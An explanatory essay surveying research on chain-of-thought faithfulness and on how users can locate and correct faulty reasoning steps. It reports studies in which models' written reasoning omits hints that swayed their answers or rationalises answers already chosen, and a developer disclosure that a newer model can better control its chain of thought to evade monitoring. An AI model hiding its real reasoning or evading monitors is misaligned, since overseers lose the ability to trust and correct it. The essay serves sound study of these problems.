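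Faithful reasoning can still be wrong. The chain that starts from 1992 and ends in 33 may be faithful. If so, this is the best case for a user who wants to correct it, because changing the year should change the answer.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all of them. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need to write the chain to compute the answer, even though the words do not describe the computation. Or it may carry information in details of wording that a reader would not notice, which researchers look for by rewording the chain and checking whether performance drops.

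### Planting a hint

In many studies of faithfulness, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option, such as a remark that an expert favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint very probably caused the switch. The researchers then read the chain of thought to see whether it mentions the hint. If it gives only the merits of the new option, it has left out the reason for the change.

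Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me* that planted cues systematically shifted the models' answers and that the explanations did not mention them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later tested reasoning models with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long, careful-looking trace is no assurance that it shows what produced the answer.

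Those figures are for two models from early 2025. Young gave the same six kinds of hint to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions. Seed-1.6-Flash mentioned 39.7% of the hints that influenced its answers, the lowest share, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale mentioned 89.9%, the highest. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. When the hint was an answer that the user seemed to favour, the models mentioned it 53.9% of the time. A user who mentions a guess can therefore change the model's answer without the reasoning showing it.

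The percentages also depend on how researchers decide whether a chain "mentions" a hint, which takes judgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates spanning 12.9 percentage points. Which text researchers read matters even more. A keyword search found mentions in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed, so someone who reads only the answer would usually miss the hint's influence.

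A hint test can detect only the cause that the researcher planted, but some unfaithful reasoning occurs without a planted hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which a model may answer yes to both "Is X > Y?" and "Is Y > X?". At least one of the two chains of reasoning argues for something false, and the pair of answers suggests that the wording of the question influenced the model.

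### Cutting the chain short

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' chains of thought short, added mistakes to them and reworded them. Young reports that how much the answers depended on the chain varied substantially from task to task.

In the cut-short test, a researcher cuts off a finished trace after, say, a tenth of its steps and makes the model answer at once. If the answer matches the one it gave after the full trace, the other nine-tenths did not change it. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared these forced answers with two other predictions of the model's final answer. One came from a probe, a small classifier given only the model's internal activity. The other came from a second language model that read the text so far and reported whether the text had reached an answer.

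On MMLU-Redux, a set of questions that mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer accurately almost from the start, well before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions started near chance, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch between the probe's rate of improvement and the reader's, where zero means that the text reveals the answer at the same rate as the model's internal activity. For DeepSeek-R1, the mismatch was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so harder questions did not remove the mismatch in every model.

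Passages in which a trace backtracks or reconsiders appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted a lot, so at least some of them evidently reflect a real change in the model's reasoning. However, the study found inconsistent evidence on whether the shift happens at the same place in the trace as the passage, so the model may not have changed course at the word "wait".

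In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that models often go from passing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before the reasoning trace ends. The steps after that point leave the answer's probability unchanged. Stopping there shortened traces by up to 55% with negligible loss of performance. A user may therefore find a real error in a step that came too late to affect the answer.

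### Corrupting a step

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) tested whether individual reasoning steps determined a model's answer. They took questions the model had answered correctly, altered one step of its reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and had the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, that step had not determined it.

Altered reasoning steps led Gemma-2-9B, a small open model, to a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school mathematics, 22.3% on general knowledge and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. In 94.5% of the mathematics cases, the model reached the right answer without commenting on the error. The errors were altered numbers or operators in mathematics and altered statements in the other tasks, so Jia and Mu also swapped the two kinds. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of school mathematics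 cases, whereas altered numbers did so in 64.5% of harder arithmetic cases. The task's difficulty for the model mattered far more than the kind of error.

This is fairly good news for correction, because users mostly correct wrong answers, which tend to come from questions that are hard for the model. But the experiment added errors to good chains, so its results may not carry over to users removing errors from bad ones.

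In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) used tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from the reasoning, such as a grade computed from a checklist. They checked whether a model's answer matched its own checklist, then edited the checklist and checked whether the answer changed to match. On a fact-checking task, 12 models passed the first check in about 72% of cases on average, but both checks in only about 49%.

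The gap was widest when the largest model had to predict a short program's output. It passed the first check in 74% of cases but both checks in only 16%. The model could work out the output from the program itself, so it was arguably sensible to ignore a trace that the researchers had spoiled. Most models also followed edits that spoiled a correct structure more reliably than edits that repaired a faulty one, which is more worrying for users. Part of this difference may come from how cases were selected, since only questions the model had got wrong needed repairs. Most of the problem disappeared when an external tool computed the decision from the structure, which suggests that models often failed at that last computation. The Qwen models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, so the results provide little evidence about long traces.

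If editing a reasoning step changes the answer, that does not prove the original step worked the way it appeared to. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) compared text edits with changes to the model's internal activity. The model had to solve puzzles by following a series of links between invented names. In one condition, they replaced a name in the written reasoning. In the other, they left the text alone and replaced the model's internal activity at that name with activity from a run in which the name was different. For Qwen3-4B, the text edit produced the predicted new answer in 88.2% of cases, and the internal change did so in 76.9%.

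They conclude that text edits overstate how much a step matters. Some of the gap may be due to limits of the internal method, because even changing the model's internal record of the underlying fact in the question worked in only 83% of cases. Users edit text, so the higher figure, for text edits, is the relevant one for predicting what their edits will do. With a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, the internal change worked in 68.4% of cases on puzzles with two links but only 29.7% on puzzles with six. This conflicts with Jia and Mu's finding that steps matter more on harder tasks, so their pattern may not hold generally.

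### Newer models and less informative text

The 2026 experiments described above mostly used open models, many of them small. Outsiders depend largely on developers' disclosures for information about the strongest commercial models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published in September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can better control what its chain of thought contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that it has seen no evidence of reasoning hidden in a code.

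These tests concern concealed misbehaviour, but a wrong launch date is a mistake that a model has no incentive to conceal. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also reported that Astra can do a greatly expanded set of tasks with no chain of thought, which matters more for ordinary corrections. If the pattern in *Reasoning Theater* and in Jia and Mu's experiment holds for such a model, its written steps will have less influence on its answers to a growing range of questions. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes a full set of faithfulness tests that could confirm this.

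### Which step depends on which?

A user who wants to change an answer has to guess which step to edit. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested how well people make a similar guess. They recruited 80 native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree and asked each 50 questions about reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B had written for simple mathematics problems.

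Each question showed a trace up to a "target" step and marked four earlier steps. Only one of the four, if removed, would have made the model write a different target step. Participants had to pick that step, and they could see how the different target step would have begun. They chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The best participant scored 48%. Neither a background in science or technology nor spending longer on a question helped. When at least half of the participants chose the same step, they were right only about 40% of the time. Accuracy was 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's.

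In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target step was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice of earlier step was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model would have started its next sentence differently. The earlier step that gives the length of each sprint is an obvious choice, but the model could do without it since the length also appears in the problem.

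Someone who picks the step with the 60 metres has understood the argument but misjudged which step steers the model's next sentence. The test doesn't measure whether people can find the premise that a conclusion needs. It also used problems that the models always solved, and a single step tends to matter least on easy problems. Still, the result suggests that reading alone may not be enough to predict which edit will change what the model writes next.

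### What users can see and edit

Chen and colleagues listed what reasoning seven providers showed in March 2026, both in their apps and through their APIs, which let other software use their models. The table gives these findings, except that the entry for Anthropic's API follows the company's later documentation.

| Provider | In the app | Through the API |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Summary | Summary |
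| Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary | Summary or nothing |
| xAI | Summary | Nothing |
| DeepSeek | Full trace | Full trace |
| Qwen | Full trace | Full trace |
| Mistral | Full trace | Full trace |

Chen and colleagues listed Anthropic's API as providing full traces, but Anthropic's *Thinking*, a documentation page that covers models as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. On recent models, the API leaves the reasoning text empty unless a developer asks for a summary. Details of the March entries for OpenAI and Google may have changed, but in November Davies and Bearman were still asking for qualified outsiders to get the raw traces, which suggests that the public does not have them.

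A summary can introduce further errors. A different model writes Anthropic's summaries, and the model that answers the question never receives them. If a user sees "launched in 1992" in a summary, the wrong year may come from the trace or from the summariser. The summary may also omit a wrong year that is in the trace, so the user can't see it to correct it.

Editing the hidden trace is harder still. Anthropic's API sends an encrypted copy of the full reasoning with each response, and developers who continue the conversation with that reasoning must return it unchanged. Anthropic's server ignores any text they add to a reasoning block that arrived empty. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, requests to some newer models also fail if the developer has altered the messages that came before the encrypted reasoning. This applies to every API account on Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos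 5.2, and to accounts opened since August 31, 2026 on four other models. A developer can avoid the error by letting the API drop the reasoning, but then the model continues without it. According to Anthropic's migration guide, developers also cannot insert a corrected step by writing the opening of Claude Fable 5.1's reply themselves.

Anthropic introduced the rule on altered messages to stop rivals from extracting Claude's reasoning and training their own models on it. The rule also means that users have to send these models corrections in a new message or as part of a new question. But someone who runs an open model on her own computer can stop the trace at any step, rewrite that step and let the model continue, as Jia and Mu did.

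### Repairing reasoning that may not be the cause

If something other than the trace produced the answer, correcting the trace may leave the cause in place. For example, a user might ask the Hubble question and add that she thinks the answer is 33. The assistant agrees and says the telescope was launched in 1992. She corrects the year to 1990. But her guess is still in the conversation, and if it produced the answer, the assistant may give another justification for 33. She would do better to start a new conversation and leave the guess out.

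Even if the trace doesn't show what produced the answer, a user can still check it as an argument. A sound argument establishes its conclusion even if the model wrote it after choosing the answer. This is enough for dates, sums and strict deductions, but not when reasons have to be weighed. An assistant that ranks job applicants may give only true and relevant reasons, yet leave out the factor that decided the ranking. A sound argument for one answer also gives little assurance about the next, because the model may have used a method that fails on a slightly different question. And if the user corrects a fault in the argument, the model may still repeat its original answer.

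A more direct check is to correct the step, have the model regenerate everything after it, and see whether the answer changes. Assistants usually generate text partly at random, so the answer might have changed anyway. Levy and colleagues avoided this by making the models always produce the most likely next fragment of text. A user without that setting can regenerate a few times without the correction and compare the answers. If the answer changes only with the correction, the corrected text influenced the new answer. This doesn't show what produced the original answer, but a user who only wants to fix that answer may not need to know.

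An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. The model may have determined the answer before the step she edited. It may have drawn the same fact from elsewhere, as with the length of James's sprints. Or it may have reached the right answer despite the error, as Gemma did on nearly all the altered mathematics chains, in which case the answer should not change. She can try correcting an earlier step, but at some point checking the answer directly will take less work.

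When a product hides the reasoning trace, a user cannot cleanly test whether correcting a step in it changes the answer. She has to send the correction as a message, and a new answer may then reflect the corrected fact or only the model's tendency to agree with her.

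## How can the faulty step be found?

A user who knows that an answer is wrong can read the reasoning from the top until she reaches the mistake, but a trace may run to hundreds of steps. Programmers face the same problem when a long program prints a wrong result. In 1982 the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro proposed a method called algorithmic debugging, in which the debugger starts from the wrong result and prompts the programmer to judge whether the intermediate results behind it are right. The search ends at a wrong result whose inputs are all right, because the step that produced it must be faulty.

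The same test works on supporting reasoning. If a step is false and all its premises are true, the fault is in that step. If a premise is false too, the user should check that premise next.

### Four questions for sixteen steps

Suppose an assistant works through 16 bank transactions, writing the new balance after each one, and its last balance disagrees with the bank's. At step 11 it subtracted $74 for a payment of $47, so every balance from there on is $27 too low. The user doesn't know this, but she can look up the bank's balance after any transaction. To find the faulty step, she compares the two balances at the middle transaction, then does the same within whichever half contains the error, halving the range each time.

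| Question | Answer | Steps that may hold the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Is the balance at step 8 right? | Yes | 9 to 16 |
| Is the balance at step 12 right? | No | 9 to 12 |
| Is the balance at step 10 right? | Yes | 11 and 12 |
| Is the balance at step 11 right? | No | 11 |

Each answer rules out half of the remaining steps, so four questions are enough wherever the mistake is. Reading from the top would have taken 11 questions. A chain of $n$ steps needs $\log_2 n$ questions, rounded up, so a trace of 97 steps needs seven.

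Finding the first fault by repeated halving requires every result before it to be right and every result after it to be wrong. Running balances usually meet this condition because each one builds on the last, but reasoning traces often don't.

### Why traces are harder to search

One reason is that errors can cancel out. If the assistant had also made the balance $30 too high at step 3 and subtracted $30 too much at step 6, the balances at steps 3 to 5 would be wrong and those at steps 6 to 10 would be right again. The four questions would get the same answers as before and lead to step 11. Correcting the mistake there would fix the final balance, but the other two mistakes would remain, and the user would get a wrong figure if she later needed the balance at step 4.

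Models also abandon lines of thought. Suppose the assistant reads from the wrong month's statement at steps 7 to 9, then notices at step 10 and goes back to the balance from step 6. The user checks step 8, finds it wrong, and searches the first half. She ends up at step 7, which the assistant discarded, so correcting it doesn't change the answer. She misses the mistake at step 11 because it is in the half she ruled out.

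Reasoning models often check and correct their own steps. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) used language models to map how the steps depend on one another in 1,260 traces from five reasoning models. These models checked recent steps 19.1 times per trace on average, about three times as often as they checked a finished answer. When a model explicitly corrected a step, the new version was more likely to be right than the old one. Most of the faulty steps were not used to derive the final answer.

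A model that writes "wait, let me check" hasn't necessarily fixed the problem. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) studied long reasoning traces and judged about 68% of such reflections useless.

The order of the steps can also mislead. A false step that directly follows a true one may contain no new mistake, only a wrong number taken from much earlier. In Lee and colleagues' maps, each step drew on between 1.3 and 2.0 earlier steps on average, and those were not always the ones just before it. A user should therefore work backwards from premise to premise, as Shapiro's method does, instead of checking the steps in reverse order. This requires knowing which steps depend on which.

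### Early models as fault-finders

Shapiro's method also needs someone who can say whether each result is right. A user who can't do this might ask a language model to find the fault, but early models did this badly. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects that change hands, logical deduction, arithmetic, and closing brackets in the right order. For the first four, people with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution and agreed almost perfectly with one another. A program did most of the marking for the bracket puzzles.

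Five language models then had to name the first faulty step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, answering correctly 52.9% of the time when the researchers asked it about each step separately and 39.8% when they gave it the whole solution at once. But when asked about each step, models also reported mistakes more often in solutions that had none.

Tyen and colleagues tested repair separately. They deleted the step containing the first mistake and everything after it, then had PaLM 2 write a different step and finish the solution, without explaining what was wrong. For comparison, they did the same at a randomly chosen step.

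| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Closing brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |

Knowing the place helped on every puzzle, but the paper's title is generous. Most wrong answers stayed wrong even when PaLM 2 restarted from exactly the right step. Some right answers also became wrong, because a solution can contain a mistake and still end correctly. (The figures for spoiled answers come from fewer than 100 solutions per puzzle, so they are rough.)

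Whether repair is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the model is already right. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on the object-tracking puzzle, repair would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but lower it from 99% to 92.8%. They also simulated fault-finders of varying accuracy. On most puzzles, the gains outweighed the losses once the fault-finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4 was less accurate than that. Repair is safer when a user already has reason to think an answer is wrong, because it is less likely to spoil a right answer.

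### What newer models can find

Models soon got much better at checking short solutions. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts mark the first error, if any, in 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems. A model's score combines its accuracy on faulty solutions with its accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't score well by flagging everything or nothing. GPT-4o scored 61.9 out of 100, and o1-mini, an early reasoning model, scored 87.9.

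The experts marked only the first error because it is often unclear whether a later step is wrong. If a solution states that $x = 2$ when it should be 3, the following steps may apply correct algebra to the wrong value. The experts found it hard to agree even on the first error. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three experts, out of at most five, gave the same verdict. They discarded about 30% of solutions, mostly because no three agreed.

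Among solutions with the right answer, 3.5% contained an error on school problems, compared with 51.8% on the hardest set. On hard problems, a right answer is therefore weak evidence that the steps leading to it are correct.

He et al. built DeltaBench to test a different task, finding every fault in a long trace. They collected 1,236 traces from reasoning models and divided each into sections, 16 on average. Models had to list all the sections that contained errors. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, had an F1 score of 40.8. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of real faults that the model flags. o1-mini, which did so well on short solutions, scored 19.9.

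Scores fell as the traces grew longer. Models found calculation errors most easily and were generally worst at spotting a bad strategy. They were also worse at checking their own traces than other models' traces. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces, which is a reason to have a different model check them.

He and colleagues tested models from 2024 and early 2025. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested more recent ones in *Reasoning Jury*, using Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced competition problems with human labels on every step. The score combines the share of faulty steps a model flags with the share of sound steps it leaves alone. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.7, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 69.5. Opus missed more than a third of the faulty steps, though most of the steps it flagged were faulty.

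Combining several checkers can make up for such gaps. In Wang and colleagues' system, several models list faults independently, then either debate them or pass their lists to a judge to merge. Three copies of a cheap open model, gpt-oss-120b, beat Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro by up to 12 points at 8% to 16% of Opus's running cost, though the comparison did not include GPT-5.4.

These scores may not be high enough for everyday use, because about 42% of the steps in Hard2Verify are faulty, and a checker's flags are less often right where faulty steps are rarer. Suppose a checker catches 84% of faulty steps and passes 84% of sound ones. If 42 of 100 steps are faulty, it flags about 35 faulty steps and 9 sound ones, so about four flags in five are right. If only five of the 100 are faulty, the same checker flags about four faulty steps and 15 sound ones, so only about one flag in five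 is right.

Checkers are also still less accurate on long traces. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) tests them on traces from models that carry out tasks with tools such as web search. On the longest quarter of these traces, the checkers' accuracy at finding the first error dropped by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Their accuracy at judging individual steps dropped less, by 3.8 to 13.5 points.

### How ReasonDiag checks a trace

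ReasonDiag, a tool from Chen and colleagues, is meant to make long traces easier to inspect. It treats each sentence as a step, and a language model sorts the steps by what they do, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or expressing doubt. The model also identifies which steps make a claim that someone could check, such as "Paris is the capital of France" as opposed to "Let us consider this approach".

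The tool then maps which steps depend on which, so that the search can run backwards. For every checkable step, it prompts a language model with the question and the trace so far to identify the step's premises, which are the earlier steps it relies on. The method comes from an earlier system called PARC, and Chen and colleagues report that it finds 90% of the premises.

Other results suggest that such maps are less dependable. Lee and colleagues' best model scored an F1 of 0.646 against maps drawn by people, though it also had to label the type of each link. Their maps also did not match measurements of how much one step influences the writing of another. A premise map can show how the steps of an argument support one another without showing what made the model write each sentence, which Levy and colleagues' participants also failed to guess.

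To check factual claims, ReasonDiag uses an open-source tool called Loki, which breaks a step into small queries, searches the web, and sorts the results into supporting evidence, opposing evidence, and irrelevant material. If the sources conflict or Loki finds none, ReasonDiag marks the step as a factual error. This rule catches more false statements but also flags obscure true ones.

ReasonDiag marks the steps that depend on a faulty one. It draws red arcs from each error to the later steps that build on it, and outlines in red any step that looks sound but rests on a faulty premise.

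### Does the solver test whether a step follows?

ReasonDiag uses Z3, a program that checks whether a set of formal statements can all be true at once, to look for logical errors. A language model translates the step and its premises into formulas, then turns the formulas into code for Z3 in a second request. Z3 checks the formulas exactly, but a mistake in the translation can still make the verdict wrong.

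The standard way to test entailment with such a solver is to negate the conclusion. Premises $P_1, \dots, P_n$ entail a conclusion $C$ if there is no way to make all the premises true and $C$ false, that is, if

$$P_1 \land \dots \land P_n \land \lnot C$$

has no solution. It isn't enough to check that the premises and the conclusion can be true together, since unrelated statements can be. The table compares the two checks on the Hubble subtraction and on the earlier argument that some ducks are birds, no birds are mammals, and therefore no ducks are mammals.

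| Step | Can the premises and the conclusion all be true? | Can the premises be true and the conclusion false? | Does the step follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 − 1990 = 35 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2025 − 1990 = 45 | No | Yes | No |
| No ducks are mammals | Yes | Yes | No |

Checking only for consistency, as in the second column, catches the bad subtraction but passes the duck argument. The third column shows the entailment test, which catches both. (It has a weakness of its own. If the premises contradict each other, as they may when a model has changed its mind partway through, the test approves any conclusion at all.)

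Chen and colleagues describe a consistency check in which a program enters the premises as constraints and the conclusion as a formula, then uses Z3 to test whether they can all be true together. They don't mention negating the conclusion. They also write that any small logical leap or unstated assumption makes Z3 return "unsatisfiable". But a leap, like the one about ducks, leaves both the conclusion and its negation compatible with the premises, so Z3 would return "satisfiable" whichever one the program tested. They prompt the model to leave out the solver code, so the prompts don't show what the program really does. If it works as described, it will catch steps that contradict their premises but miss steps that merely fail to follow from them.

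### Seven false alarms in ten

Chen and colleagues tested ReasonDiag on 13 traces from DeltaBench. The traces contained 2,030 sentences, and ten annotators labelled the 1,171 that were checkable. For comparison, GPT-5 judged each sentence with a yes-or-no prompt taken from Tyen and colleagues.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonDiag | 0.801 | 0.306 | 0.386 |
| GPT-5 with a yes-or-no prompt | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.470 |

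Averaged over the 13 traces, with each trace counting equally, ReasonDiag found about eight in ten of the faulty sentences, and about seven in ten of its flags were false alarms. GPT-5 found between six and seven in ten, and fewer than six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Going by these averages, if there were ten faulty sentences, a user would find eight with ReasonDiag by checking about 26 flags, or between six and seven with GPT-5 alone by checking about 15. To find the extra one or two faults, she would have to check about ten more false alarms.

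Chen and colleagues chose this trade-off deliberately. They argue that a missed error sends the user back to search the whole trace, while a false alarm only adds one more sentence to check. That is reasonable if the user can dismiss false alarms quickly, and many come in groups. About 44% of the false alarms arose because ReasonDiag wrongly flagged one step and then flagged the steps that depended on it. In one trace, it marked a claim about sums of consecutive integers as false because its web search had found a similar but not equivalent claim. It then flagged 18 sentences in a row. A user who sees that the original claim is true can dismiss them together.

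ReasonDiag's precision also varied widely between traces, from 0.05 to 0.79. It averaged 0.43 on the eight traces with fewer than 100 checkable sentences and 0.11 on the five longer ones, where GPT-5 alone averaged 0.32. Thirteen traces are too few to establish a pattern, but ReasonDiag seems to produce the most false alarms on long traces, where people most need help.

### What users thought of it

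Before building the tool, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine participants, who looked for errors in a sample trace. Several called the traces too long and repetitive. Four said they couldn't follow the reasoning from premises to conclusions, especially where it branched or corrected itself. Participants checked claims by searching the web or relying on what they already knew, and one asked for a tool that "reviews each step and flags possible errors".

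Sixteen other people, recruited from a university, then tried the finished tool in sessions of about 50 minutes, each examining two faulty traces. The mathematics undergraduate who found the borrowing mistake worked much as Shapiro's method prescribes. She started at the final answer, saw from its red outline that it depended on an error, and followed the red links back to the step where the error began.

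The other trace came from DeepSeek-R1 and concerned a baseball player's statistics from 1977. A machine-learning student noticed that the model first gave a figure with the words "but I'm not sure" and later treated it as established, without new evidence. He also found that the model gathered facts about another player, Roy White, but never made the comparison it needed. This second fault was a missing step, which a sentence-by-sentence checker is not designed to find, because no single sentence was false.

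Participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 on a seven-point scale for locating faulty steps and 6.00 for judging whether a trace was correct. They rated its display of how errors spread 5.44, and one participant complained that they could not tell which steps were connected when many lines crossed. Another said that working out why a step was wrong still took a "fair amount of reasoning". Several wanted to correct the errors as well as see them, which the tool does not allow.

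Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool helps more than reading the plain text, but their interviews can't support that comparison because no group worked from the text alone. The ratings show that people liked the tool after a guided tour, but they don't measure whether people found more errors or found them faster. Testing that requires controlled experiments like those researchers have run on other interactive displays of reasoning.

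ReasonDiag works best with the full trace. Chen and colleagues say that when a product shows only a summary, the tool can check it in less detail if the summary has enough steps.

### Signals from inside the model

All these methods read the text of the trace. With an open model, a program can also use information that the text doesn't show. Kim, Falet and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Based Correction of Reasoning Chains for Language Models*, use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible continuations. They attach a label, true or false, to every step and look for the set of labels that the model finds most probable together with the correct answer. For a question $x$, a chain $z$ and a correct answer $y^*$, the score of a set of labels $v$ is

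$$R(v) = P(v \mid x, z) \times P(y^* \mid x, z, v).$$

The first factor measures how plausible the labels are given the chain, and the second measures how well they lead to the right answer. If a step wrongly dates Hubble's launch to 1992 and the correct final answer is 35, marking that step false should make 35 more probable and so raise the score.

A chain of 16 steps has 65,536 possible sets of labels, so the program doesn't try them all. It starts from a good guess, flips one label at a time, and keeps the change whenever the score rises. Sometimes it also accepts a lower score, so that it doesn't get stuck.

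The search needs the correct answer, which a user normally doesn't have, so Kim and colleagues use the labels it finds to train a second version that works without the answer. They report that this version is about as accurate as the search and improved final answers by up to 25%. They tested models with eight billion parameters or fewer on logic puzzles about invented categories and on school mathematics. They planted the errors themselves, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to detect, since the model presumably gave them a high probability when it wrote them.

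Other work looks at internal activity directly. The probe that Boppana and colleagues used to predict a model's answer could in principle learn to predict faulty steps instead, given enough labelled examples. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one way to produce them. GPT-5 writes a natural-sounding trace, makes an arithmetic error at the earliest plausible point, and stops there. Researchers then know exactly where the fault is and can study how another model recovers from it. Methods like probing need access to the model's internals, so people using a commercial chat product cannot apply them.

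Even reliably locating a faulty step may not be enough to repair it well. Wang and colleagues had a model retry 877 competition solutions in which their system had found faults. The model got 71.2% right when told only which steps were faulty, and 76.2% when also given a description of each fault and its severity.

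## How is a corrected step given back to the model?

Once a user has found a faulty step, she still has to get the correction to the model. The ways of doing this differ in how much of the old reasoning the model reads again. Suppose an assistant answers the Hubble question with this chain:

1. Find the launch year and subtract it from 2025.
2. Hubble launched in 1992.
3. 2025 − 1992 = 33, so the answer is 33.

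The user wants to change 1992 to 1990. The table compares five ways of doing so.

| Method | What the model reads | What stays of the old chain | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment in the next message | Question, old reply, comment | Everything, including 1992 | A whole new reply |
| Edited step that the model continues | Question, step 1, corrected step 2 | Step 1 | Step 3 and the answer |
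| Edited chain in a new prompt | Question and edited chain | Whatever the edit leaves in | A whole new chain and answer |
| Edited program | Nothing | Every line except the edited one | The computed result |
| Interruption during the reasoning | Question, trace so far, correction | The trace so far, including 1992 | The rest of the trace and the answer |

In any chat product, a user can correct the wrong year in a comment, but both years then stay in the conversation. If the user instead edits the step and has the model continue from there, the wrong year and the subtraction that relied on it are both removed. Continuing from an edited step usually requires an open model. Anyone can paste the edited reasoning into a new conversation, but the model then reasons from scratch and may repeat the wrong year, 1992.

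The program in this case would have two lines, `launch = 1992` and `answer = 2025 - launch`. If the user changes 1992 to 1990 and runs the program again, it will always return 35. Somov and colleagues saw a similar benefit when an external tool, rather than the model, computed decisions from a checklist. Using a program works only for questions that a formula can answer, and the user must be able to read the formula in case the error is there.

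### Choosing which answers to correct

Cai, Chang and Han (2023), in *Human-in-the-Loop through Chain-of-Thought*, presented the Manual Correction System, an early system for editing chains of thought. It saved labour by sending people only the answers that were likely to be wrong. GPT-3 wrote five chains for each question, and the system measured how much their answers disagreed. If $p_a$ is the share of chains that end in answer $a$, the score is the entropy

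$$-\sum_a p_a \log p_a.$$

Five chains score 0 if they all end in 35, about 0.67 if three end in 35 and two in 33, and about 1.61 if all five answers differ. People corrected the reasoning for the 40% of questions with the highest scores.

The filter worked well on AddSub, a set of school arithmetic problems. GPT-3's first answer was right 97.6% of the time when all five chains agreed and 53.3% of the time when they didn't. But the filter misses any mistake a model makes in every chain, as it might with Hubble's launch year.

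For each selected question, a person read the most probable chain and could change, delete or add a sentence. GPT-3 then answered again with the corrected chain in its prompt. The table compares the results with those of a majority vote among the five chains, which needs no human work.

| Questions | One chain | Majority vote | Manual correction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SingleEq (one-equation problems) | 85.0% | 89.2% | 92.5% | 94.1% |
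| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 56.5% | 58.9% | 61.6% | 62.9% |
| StrategyQA (general knowledge) | 60.1% | 61.4% | 60.9% | 62.2% |

Cai and colleagues found that people fixed miscalculations and missing unit conversions, while voting helped more when GPT-3 had misread the question. Combining human corrections with voting therefore worked best.

Their examples also show a problem with measuring corrections by accuracy. In one, GPT-3 had to name the number made of 3 hundreds, 8 tens and 3 ones. It wrote 303, and the person changed this to 383, the answer. In another, the person added a sentence subtracting 36 willows from 47 oaks to get 11, again the answer. GPT-3 only had to copy these results. In a third, the person deleted an irrelevant step about Skittles from a problem about oranges, which added no new information. When the fault is in the last step, it is hard to correct it without stating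 the answer, so a gain in accuracy may be weak evidence that the model can reason from a correction.

Cai and colleagues also weighed costs against benefits. They put the cost of one GPT-3 call at \$0.08 and of one human correction at \$0.0625, or 30 seconds at the US minimum wage. Each question needed six calls, and 40% needed a correction, so the average cost was

$$6 \times 0.08 + 0.4 \times 0.0625 = \$0.505.$$

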